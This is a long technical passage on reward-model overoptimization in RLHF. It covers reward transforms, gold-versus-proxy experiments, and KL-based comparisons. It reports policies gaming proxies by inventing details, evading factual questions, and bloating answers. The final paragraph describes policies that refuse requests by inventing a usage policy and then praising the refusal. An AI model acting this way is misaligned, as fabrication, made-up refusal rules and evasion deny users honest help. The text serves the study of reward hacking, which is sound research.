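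The collapsed agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable. In a replay of a smaller model, the agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy agent, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. Its predictions were perfect and it made fewer invalid moves, but it completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

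Wang then kept the prediction reward and removed only the division by the standard deviation. Success recovered to 51.6%, about the same as the baseline. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor harmed. RLOO, PPO and REINFORCE++ (which normalizes across the batch) also avoided collapse with the same prediction reward. However, when Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero for the next 50 steps, even though the advantages shrank to about 0.1.

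Another control used random rewards with the same variance at each step. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not collapse. Amplified noise was therefore harmful, but total failure also required a signal that the agent could learn to control, such as the one a flawed reward model provides.

Wang concludes that Fu and colleagues' principle of keeping rewards bounded no longer holds when rewards are normalized within groups. The algebra supports this conclusion about scale, and the 6-7-8-9 example shows the same cancellation. The collapse is weaker evidence about reward models, because most runs used a single random seed, all the models compared came from one family, and predicting observations had little to do with finishing the task. Small differences in a reward model's scores at least partly reflect quality, so amplifying them may help.

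Wang's second proposition is that a signal stops influencing the advantages once its spread within the group is negligible compared with the other sources of spread and the small constant in the denominator. If developers add a sigmoid reward to another reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, the sigmoid reward will hardly affect the advantages when it is saturated and the test results differ within a group. But if every response passes, the sigmoid reward will be the only source of differences, and dividing by the group's spread will scale those differences back up to full size.

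### The order of two responses never changes

Capping the reward can weaken the push on the policy, but it can't reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model scores response A above response B, any increasing transform gives A at least as much reward as B. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by a positive number also preserve the order. PAR's average over several references does too, because every sigmoid in the average rises with the raw score. A ceiling or rounding can produce a tie.

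No such transform can correct the order of two stories that the reward model ranks wrongly. If a story stuffed with "galactic" scores 9 and a better story scores 8, GRPO still favours the first. In the group from the table, the sigmoid would reduce the first story's lead from 0.89 to 0.23, which helps a little, but the worse story would still be ahead. A separate judge that compares the stories directly might rank them correctly, but the correction would come from the new judge, not from turning its verdicts into win rates.

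A transform can still change which of two *policies* earns more on average. Suppose one policy always produces responses with a centred score of 4, and another produces 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The second has the higher average raw score, 5 against 4. After the sigmoid, the first has the higher average, 0.98 against 0.75. This can discourage an exploit that earns a few very high scores but makes other answers worse. It does not discourage an opening compliment that adds 0.4 to every response's score, because any strictly increasing transform still gives a response a higher reward with the compliment than without it.

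## How does a second, gold reward model reveal hidden divergence?

A reward model's scores, transformed or not, don't show which of its rankings are wrong. Finding those errors requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. Because human ratings are expensive, researchers often use a larger reward model, which they call the gold reward model.

### An experiment with a known truth

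Gao and colleagues introduced the usual design, which has four steps:

1. A large gold model, which never changes, scores pairs of responses to the same prompt. The experimenters mark the higher-scoring response as preferred.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels, just as an ordinary reward model learns from people's choices.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores.
4. At regular intervals, both models score the policy's responses. The gold scores go into a log and never affect an update.

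The gold model's scores define quality, so the experimenters know how good each response is. If the policy exploits the proxy's mistakes, the proxy score rises without a matching rise in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 labelled comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

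Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried something similar earlier that year with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The gap between the two scores widened as they rose.

Reward models can also score on different scales, so besides shifting each model's zero point, Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also rescaled the proxies, because narrow and clear wins had produced the same label, which made the size of the proxies' score differences unreliable. After these corrections, they interpreted the gap between the proxy and gold curves as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the proxy.

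Some gap will appear even if nothing dramatic is going on. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Responses with high proxy scores will then tend to have both high quality and lucky noise, and on average

$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real, so quality keeps rising even as the gap widens. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall, and they attribute the falls in their experiments mainly to policies producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than a decline in the share of proxy gain that is real.

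### How much of the gain is real?

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured that share directly. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters using RLOO with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and did not pass the proxy's scores through a sigmoid or convert them to ranks. Each run lasted 600 steps. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 500 test prompts, and all the reward models scored the answers.

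The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. After dropping near-ties, the researchers used the gold models' preferences to label 111,515 pairs for training the proxy reward models. The Qwen proxy learned faster than the Llama proxy, so they gave it fewer pairs, and both proxies agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs. They standardized all scores against the same set of starting-model responses, so proxy and gold gains are in the same units.

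Their capture index is the share of the proxy gain that the gold score does not support:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}}$$

The index measures both gains from the start of training. Suppose that by step 300 the proxy score has risen by 2.0 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.5. The index is 1 − 1.5/2.0 = 0.25. By step 600, the proxy gain has reached 2.5 and the gold gain is still 1.5, so the index is 0.40. But all of the proxy gain between those two steps was unsupported. The index understates this recent divergence because it covers the whole run.

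An index of 1 means that the gold score is at its starting value, and a higher index means that it has fallen below that value. A negative index means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score. Wang, Du and colleagues calculate the index only once the proxy gain reaches 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a smaller gain gives erratic results.

At step 600, the average index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and proxy. In one run with a Qwen policy and proxy, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising.

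As a rough baseline, the noise formula implies that the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain on standardized scores should equal the correlation between the two scores, which was about 0.71 for these proxies. Noise alone would then produce a constant index of about 0.29. The run's index began well below that and finished above it, which suggests that the proxy became less reliable as the policy changed.

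The gold score hardly fell in any of the main runs, dropping at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. Wang, Du and colleagues measured this drop on a smoothed curve because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. In simulations with no real decline, the measured drop was 0.09 without smoothing and 0.02 with it. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the drop grew in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

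### What a flat gold curve can hide

Gold scores sometimes fall while proxy scores rise. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rewards from written grading criteria, a medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. A developer watching for that pattern would have found almost nothing wrong with the policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained.

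Those policies had nevertheless learned some bad behaviors. The researchers asked them 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and 300 ordinary factual questions. The table gives the results at step 600, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered |
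|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

Before this training, the Qwen policy invented details 83% of the time and left 10% of the factual questions unanswered. The Llama policy invented details 95% of the time and left 21% unanswered. Training against the Qwen proxy led to invented details nearly every time. After training against the Llama proxy, the policies had learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it.

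The gold models could detect invented details, scoring them 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest admissions of uncertainty on the starting models' responses. But the 500 test prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist, so the invented details barely affected the gold curve. The choice of test prompts can therefore matter as much as the choice of gold model in revealing divergence.

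An average can also stay flat because large changes cancel out. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward was based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, with each count capped at three standard deviations from the starting model's average. For comparison, they logged a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

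Accuracy on the test questions meanwhile fell from 50% to 7.2%. The starting model got 50% of the questions right, got 40% wrong and left the rest unanswered, for an average true reward of 0.10. The trained model answered only 11%, for an average of about 0.03. Most of its responses hit the 256-token limit, which probably cut off the required answer line. The cap on length didn't prevent this because it would have taken effect only at about 308 words, too long to fit in 256 tokens. Plotting right, wrong and missing answers separately would have shown the collapse at once.

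### Applying the test to a transform

A developer can test a sigmoid or a ranking method by training two policies that differ only in the transform, then scoring both policies' responses with the raw proxy and the gold model. Comparing the *transformed* reward with the gold score could hide the divergence the test is meant to reveal. The table shows an invented run in which every response at a given step has the same centred score, and the raw score has a standard deviation of 2 points.

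| Step | Centred score | Sigmoid reward | Win rate within group | Gold gain (standard deviations) | Capture index from raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 200 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.70 |

Between steps 400 and 600, the sigmoid reward and the gold score are both flat, so they appear to agree, but the raw score doubles. A capture index based on the win rate would require dividing by zero.

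The two policies should also share one fixed set of standardizing constants. Restandardizing the scores at every checkpoint would reset their average to zero and flatten the curve again.

The proxy must also be the same for both policies, because a better proxy lowers the index by itself. Wang, Du and colleagues show this with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With 64 responses, the average index fell from 0.42 to 0.17 as the proxies' training data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Updating the proxy during the experiment has a similar effect. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the proxy between rounds on all the preference data accumulated so far, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. If only one of the policies had a retrained proxy, researchers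 might wrongly attribute the proxy's effect to the transform.

Comparing the policies at the same training step can also mislead. If the sigmoid has slowed training, its policy will have raised the proxy score less and may have a lower index for that reason alone. A fairer comparison uses gold scores at points where the raw proxy scores have risen equally. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and PPO looked much more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores than against KL divergence.

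Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid transform in roughly this way, though their labels came from humans instead of a gold model. They trained policies on raw and transformed scores from a reward model with 220 million parameters. They then scored both sets of policies with a much larger reward model that they had never trained a policy against. But the larger model had learned from the same human preferences as the small one, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. They also used PaLM 2 as a separate judge.

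### Mistakes that both models make

If the proxy and gold scores are on the same scale, each can be written as true quality q plus an error:

$$(q + e_{\text{proxy}}) - (q + e_{\text{gold}}) = e_{\text{proxy}} - e_{\text{gold}}$$

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two reward models' scores, so the gap measures only how much their errors differ. If an opening compliment adds 0.4 to both scores, the gap stays at zero and the gold curve rises, although the responses are no better. The gap can also widen without any exploitation, for example if the gold model gives a harmless new format lower scores.

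In the four-step design, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it is likely to inherit that model's biases. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy probably will too. The experiment treats the gold scores as true by definition, so this shared bias counts as an error only when somebody applies the results to human users. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

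Reward models that share pretraining can make the same mistakes even when they don't share labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models of each size that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. For any one task and size, all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one was used to pick the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run overrated its picks, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. Using different pretraining runs didn't fully solve the problem, because assistants still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats that every reward model overrated.

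Adding more reward models can't expose an error that all of them make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a substitution. Suppose every model gives a bonus for a confident tone. If we count that bonus as part of true quality instead of as part of each model's error, every score stays the same, so the scores can't show whether confident answers are better or merely overrated. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking against at least one outside measure, and preferably two with unrelated errors, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

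Wang, Du and colleagues compared their gold scores with other models' verdicts on 444 pairs of responses. Their two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs. Two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which is unrelated to the policies, agreed with the combined gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. A third judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if each undecided pair counts as half an agreement.

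These figures suggest that the gold score's overall direction is reliable. Random disagreements on about one pair in seven would largely average out over 500 prompts, but a preference shared by all the models would not. The higher agreement between the gold models may be partly because both belong to the Skywork series. They also build on Qwen and Llama, as the proxies do, so the gold score could be missing some exploitation.

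### Cleaner labels than people provide

Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one, however small the difference. But human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their study repeated the design with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed.

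Averaging the scores of five proxies prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. A transform that works well against a proxy trained on clean labels could also fail with noisy labels, so it makes sense to test it under both conditions.

Some results persist despite label noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend was the same, though the curve fitted less closely, when they sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the result doesn't show how noisy labels affect a policy in training.

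Simulating human error as random noise also understates how much harm that error can do, because more data can average out random mistakes but not a consistent preference for answers that merely look thorough.

### Accurate reward models can still train worse policies

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of what a policy will learn from it. Wang, Du and colleagues used Qwen and Llama proxy reward models that were equally accurate, yet the same Qwen policy learned to invent details when trained with one and to avoid questions when trained with the other.

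*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that compared two stories and wrote a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter gold model supplied their training labels. The reward models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the reward models that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings from the gold model.

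A later version of a judge could also train a worse policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. In another run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge had reached 542.

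The evidence against reasoning judges is weaker than the seven-to-one result suggests. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold model answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies trained with judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen model to compare the best policies in two of the settings, it chose the policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

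The gold model also gave high ratings to a policy that had become very repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition across the whole set.

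## Does the transform improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, or only stop training earlier?

Once a run has passed its best point, anything that slows or stops it will leave the policy with a higher final score. A transform can therefore beat an overoptimized baseline just by slowing training, without improving quality at a given distance from the starting model. To check for this, researchers plot the gold score or win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. This quality-KL curve lets them compare policies that have moved equally far, regardless of how many steps each one took.

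### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that describes the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the rise in gold score in their PPO runs closely followed

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the returns diminish. The same a worked for reward models of every size, while b was smaller for larger reward models.

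Quality peaks where the slope of R is zero:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}$$

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of b times d_peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, or a KL of 106, and its height is 3.09.

| KL divergence | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.09 |
| 400 | 20 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 28 | 0 |

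Suppose a baseline run and a run with a sigmoid follow the same curve of gain against KL, but the baseline continues to a KL of 400 while the sigmoid run stops at 100. The sigmoid run finishes with a higher gain, 3.09 against 2.03, only because it stopped earlier. The baseline policy had the same gain of 3.09 when it passed a KL of 100.

Changing the curve itself could improve quality much more. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak to a KL of about 400 and raise it to 5.02.

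The formula is a convenient summary and probably not a law. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start of training. Gao and colleagues fixed the slope by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but this version predicted later scores worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the original formula also fits GPT-4's judgments of models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well.

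### The KL penalty as a precedent

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. They trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at a given distance was the same for every penalty strength.

The penalty raised the raw score at a given KL, but the extra points did not correspond to any extra quality. Anyone who plotted only the raw score against KL would have wrongly concluded that the penalty made training more efficient. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

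In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty with GRPO and a newer gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar exploitation, and they left the penalty out of their main runs. This fits the argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that KL control only shrinks the set of policies that training can choose from. Training still optimizes the same flawed reward within that set.

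In PPO runs by Fu and colleagues, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw score and improved the win rate, and lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect. They take this as evidence for bounding rewards. It is good evidence that bounding improves the final policy, but stopping the baseline sooner could have produced the same changes.

### Four ways to beat the baseline

If a run with a transformed reward finishes with higher quality than an overoptimized baseline, its quality at a given distance from the starting model may be higher, the same or even lower. If it is the same, the run may have stopped moving away from the starting model, or it may just be moving more slowly.

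The table shows all four cases, calculated with the formula. After the same number of steps, the baseline has reached a KL of 400 and a gold gain of 2.03, while the transformed run has reached a KL of only 100. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty, so if a run at a KL of 100 is still moving away from the starting model, doubling its steps would bring it to about 400.

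| Case | Gain now, at KL 100 | KL after twice as many steps | Gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher curve (b = 0.28) | 3.55 | 400 | 3.22 |
| Same curve, stopped | 3.09 | 100 | 3.09 |
| Same curve, slower | 3.09 | 400 | 2.03 |
| Lower curve (b = 0.32) | 2.63 | 400 | 0.83 |

All four transformed runs currently beat the baseline's 2.03, including the one whose transform lowered quality at every distance from the starting model. Quality eventually declines even in the run on the higher curve.

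An early-stopped baseline is the control that needs the fewest resources. A researcher saves checkpoints from the baseline run, picks the best one using one set of prompts and compares it with the transformed policy on another set. Using separate prompts keeps a lucky score during selection from inflating the checkpoint's result in the comparison. Here the baseline's checkpoint at a KL of 100 scores 3.09, which is higher than the run on the lower curve, equal to both runs on the same curve and lower than the run on the higher curve.

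Early stopping can be a strong baseline. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, stopping this way substantially improved the results from a standard reward model and did better than adding a KL penalty.

Training for longer shows whether a run has stopped or is only slow. Training the baseline at a lower learning rate tests whether smaller updates explain the gain. They could if a saturated sigmoid shrinks the advantages and the algorithm doesn't scale them back up. Slower training may also change how quality varies with distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's own limit on each update makes KL grow much more slowly, and that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they don't know why.

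Matching policies on both KL and raw score is more informative than matching on either alone. A policy fully optimized on raw scores has, by definition, the highest average raw score possible at its KL. If a transform works by discouraging exploitation, its policy should have a lower raw score than a well-trained baseline at the same KL, but a higher gold score. If both scores are higher, the baseline run probably had some other problem, such as an unstable critic, and the transform helped by fixing it.

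Comparing policies at the same KL can also give a different result from comparing them at the same raw score. In the KL-penalty experiment, policies with and without the penalty were equally good at the same KL. At the same raw score, the penalized policy would have moved less far from the starting model. It would therefore look worse before the quality peak, when moving further still improves quality, and better after the peak.

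Each of these controls needs more than one run per method. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained the same KL-regularized setup with five random seeds and got a median win rate of 51.5% against the starting model, but a lowest win rate of 11.9%. A researcher who compared a transform with only the lowest run would have found a very large improvement.

A transform that only stops training at a good point may still be useful, since it saves the developer from finding that point with expensive quality checks. But a sigmoid saturates at a centred score that depends on the chosen reference, and nothing ensures that quality peaks there. A developer would have to check whether it does again for each new reward model.

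### A test on whole curves

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested LSC, their log-sigmoid transform, by comparing whole curves. They used PPO to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each method, they ran eight KL coefficients for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence, and gave one point on the curve.

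Comparing the methods at the same KL-penalty coefficient would have been misleading. For helpfulness, the coefficients ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores, but only from 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. LSC needs a weaker penalty to reach the same KL because, once its reward saturates, moving the policy further from the starting model gains little reward.

The LSC policies had higher win rates at every KL level on both tasks, according to both PaLM 2 and the larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. PaLM 2 compared each response with one from the starting model. To reduce the effect of presentation order, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues gave it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

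The way wins were counted with the larger reward model may also have favoured LSC. For helpfulness, a response won if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is also LSC's reference point. Training on raw scores keeps rewarding gains far above that percentile, but those gains don't add to the win count. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the results were similar with other percentiles and PaLM 2 compared responses directly.

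Counts of two known shortcuts are more direct evidence of reduced exploitation. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores often formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores repeatedly told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both shortcuts were much less common with LSC.

Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as the theory predicts, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Taking the log-sigmoid without first subtracting the reference score made results worse, probably because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant.

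A transform can improve quality at a given KL without reducing exploitation. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, adding the two LSC rewards beat a weighted sum of the raw scores even at low KL, where they saw little reward hacking. They attribute this part of the gain to how LSC combines goals, since a very high score on one can't make up for a poor score on the other. At high KL, the model trained on the weighted sum began to exploit the reward models, and the gap became much larger.

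These experiments are good evidence for the higher-curve explanation. Their baselines were converged runs with different penalties instead of early-stopped checkpoints, but if the KL penalty acts like early stopping, both kinds of baseline should lie on about the same curve.

### How high can any curve go?

A transform adds no information about which responses people prefer, and this limits what it can achieve. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gain in true quality from M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

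$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The bound combines two limits. First, moving K nats from the starting model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt, and they give no information about other responses. The best of N normally distributed values is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even a policy that always found the best known response could gain at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

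If p is 0.01 and there are 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. The gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations, even with a KL budget above 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7.

The proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so it covers every sigmoid, ceiling, rank or win rate computed from a fixed reward model's scores. None of these can lift the limit, but a new judge with information the reward model lacks could.

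An ordinary training run may end far below the limit, so a transform could still improve quality. If a policy gets worse after its peak, a transform that prevents the decline produces a better final policy from the same comparisons. A developer can't use the limit to estimate how much a real run could improve, because the limit assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed, and that the starting model has no information about quality beyond the average.

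In Aouad and colleagues' tests with clean labels, the predicted dependence on M explained 97–99% of the variation in the largest gold gains, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Their best-of-n tests couldn't have detected any benefit from transforming a single reward model's scores, because a strictly increasing transform doesn't change which response scores highest.

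Some methods try to get closer to the limit without changing the reward's scale. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. They reason that true quality should change smoothly between similar responses, so if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. Sharp peaks contain many such pairs.

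Ackermann and colleagues' method produced higher win rates than a KL penalty in RLHF, as judged by a GPT model. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it does not rule out broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong. A saturated sigmoid creates such regions because it flattens the reward around both good and bad responses. The gradient grew as one of their policies began to exploit a judge, but a sigmoid without rescaling could keep the gradient small during the same kind of exploitation.

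### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a different reason to bound rewards. They prove that a policy can sometimes reach an arbitrarily high average raw score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Such a policy may be no better than the starting model. This can happen when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

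The construction makes responses with scores above t appear with probability c/t and leaves the policy otherwise almost unchanged. Their scores exceed t, so they add at least about c to the average. If P(t) is the starting model's probability of producing a score above t, the KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(t)}$$

The table uses c = 5 and compares a heavy tail, P(t) = t⁻³, with a light one, P(t) = e⁻ᵗ. The average raw score rises by at least 5 in every case.

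| t | Share of responses above t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail | Largest possible rise in average sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.00005 |

With the heavy tail, the exploit requires less divergence from the starting model as it becomes rarer and more extreme. A KL penalty can't prevent it because there is almost no divergence to penalize. A sigmoid removes the incentive because even a score of 100,000 becomes a reward of no more than 1.

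The sigmoid has to be applied to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a bounded function to the *average* raw score makes things worse. If the average starts at 0, the exploit in the bottom row would raise it to 5 and the sigmoid of the average to 0.993, so better responses could add almost nothing. PAR and LSC both transform each response before averaging, which avoids this problem.

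It is unclear whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have diverged from Llama 2's chat model by 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

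Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the scores most likely fell because errors and quality are related, so the responses that a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

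If the errors depend on quality, bounding the reward solves only part of the problem, because it protects against rare responses with absurd scores but not against modest, frequent bonuses like the one for "galactic". Bounding can also distort a goal that has extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

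### When KL is the wrong ruler

Comparing runs at the same KL works best when they use the same training method. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much each has optimized. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and much of the movement may not improve the reward.

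Even for best-of-n, the usual formula for KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, often gives too high a value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Consider a model that answers yes or no with equal probability. Always choosing the better answer moves it 0.69 nats from its starting point, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate for long responses that are unlikely to repeat, but much less accurate for answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

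Best-of-n also shows that a policy can score well on a reward model while staying close to the starting model. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate against the starting model, as ranked by the reward model, is at most n/(n + 1), and comes close to this when repeated responses are rare. With ten samples and few repeats, the win rate is therefore about 91% at a distance of no more than 1.4 nats. A PPO or GRPO policy that reaches the same win rate at 50 nats has changed in many ways that were not needed to reach it.

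Response length can distort the comparison too, because a response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats from the starting model with 200-token responses and 20 nats with 400-token responses. A transform that makes responses longer therefore shifts its points to the right, even if the drift per token stays the same. Also reporting KL per token would show whether length caused the shift. Methods that drift faster for other reasons, as Choi and colleagues' rank-based training does, may also look better or worse depending on whether the plot uses training steps or KL.

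Other measures of distance penalize the same change differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio between the two models' probabilities instead of its logarithm. Raising the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats of KL, but about 100 units of chi-squared divergence. With chi-squared regularization, the median win rate was 52.8%, slightly above the 51.5% with KL, and the worst of the five seeds reached 52.0%, compared with 11.9% with KL.

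The quality measure also needs checking. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies reached very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising the refusal. Those runs would appear on a much higher curve in a plot of quality against KL.

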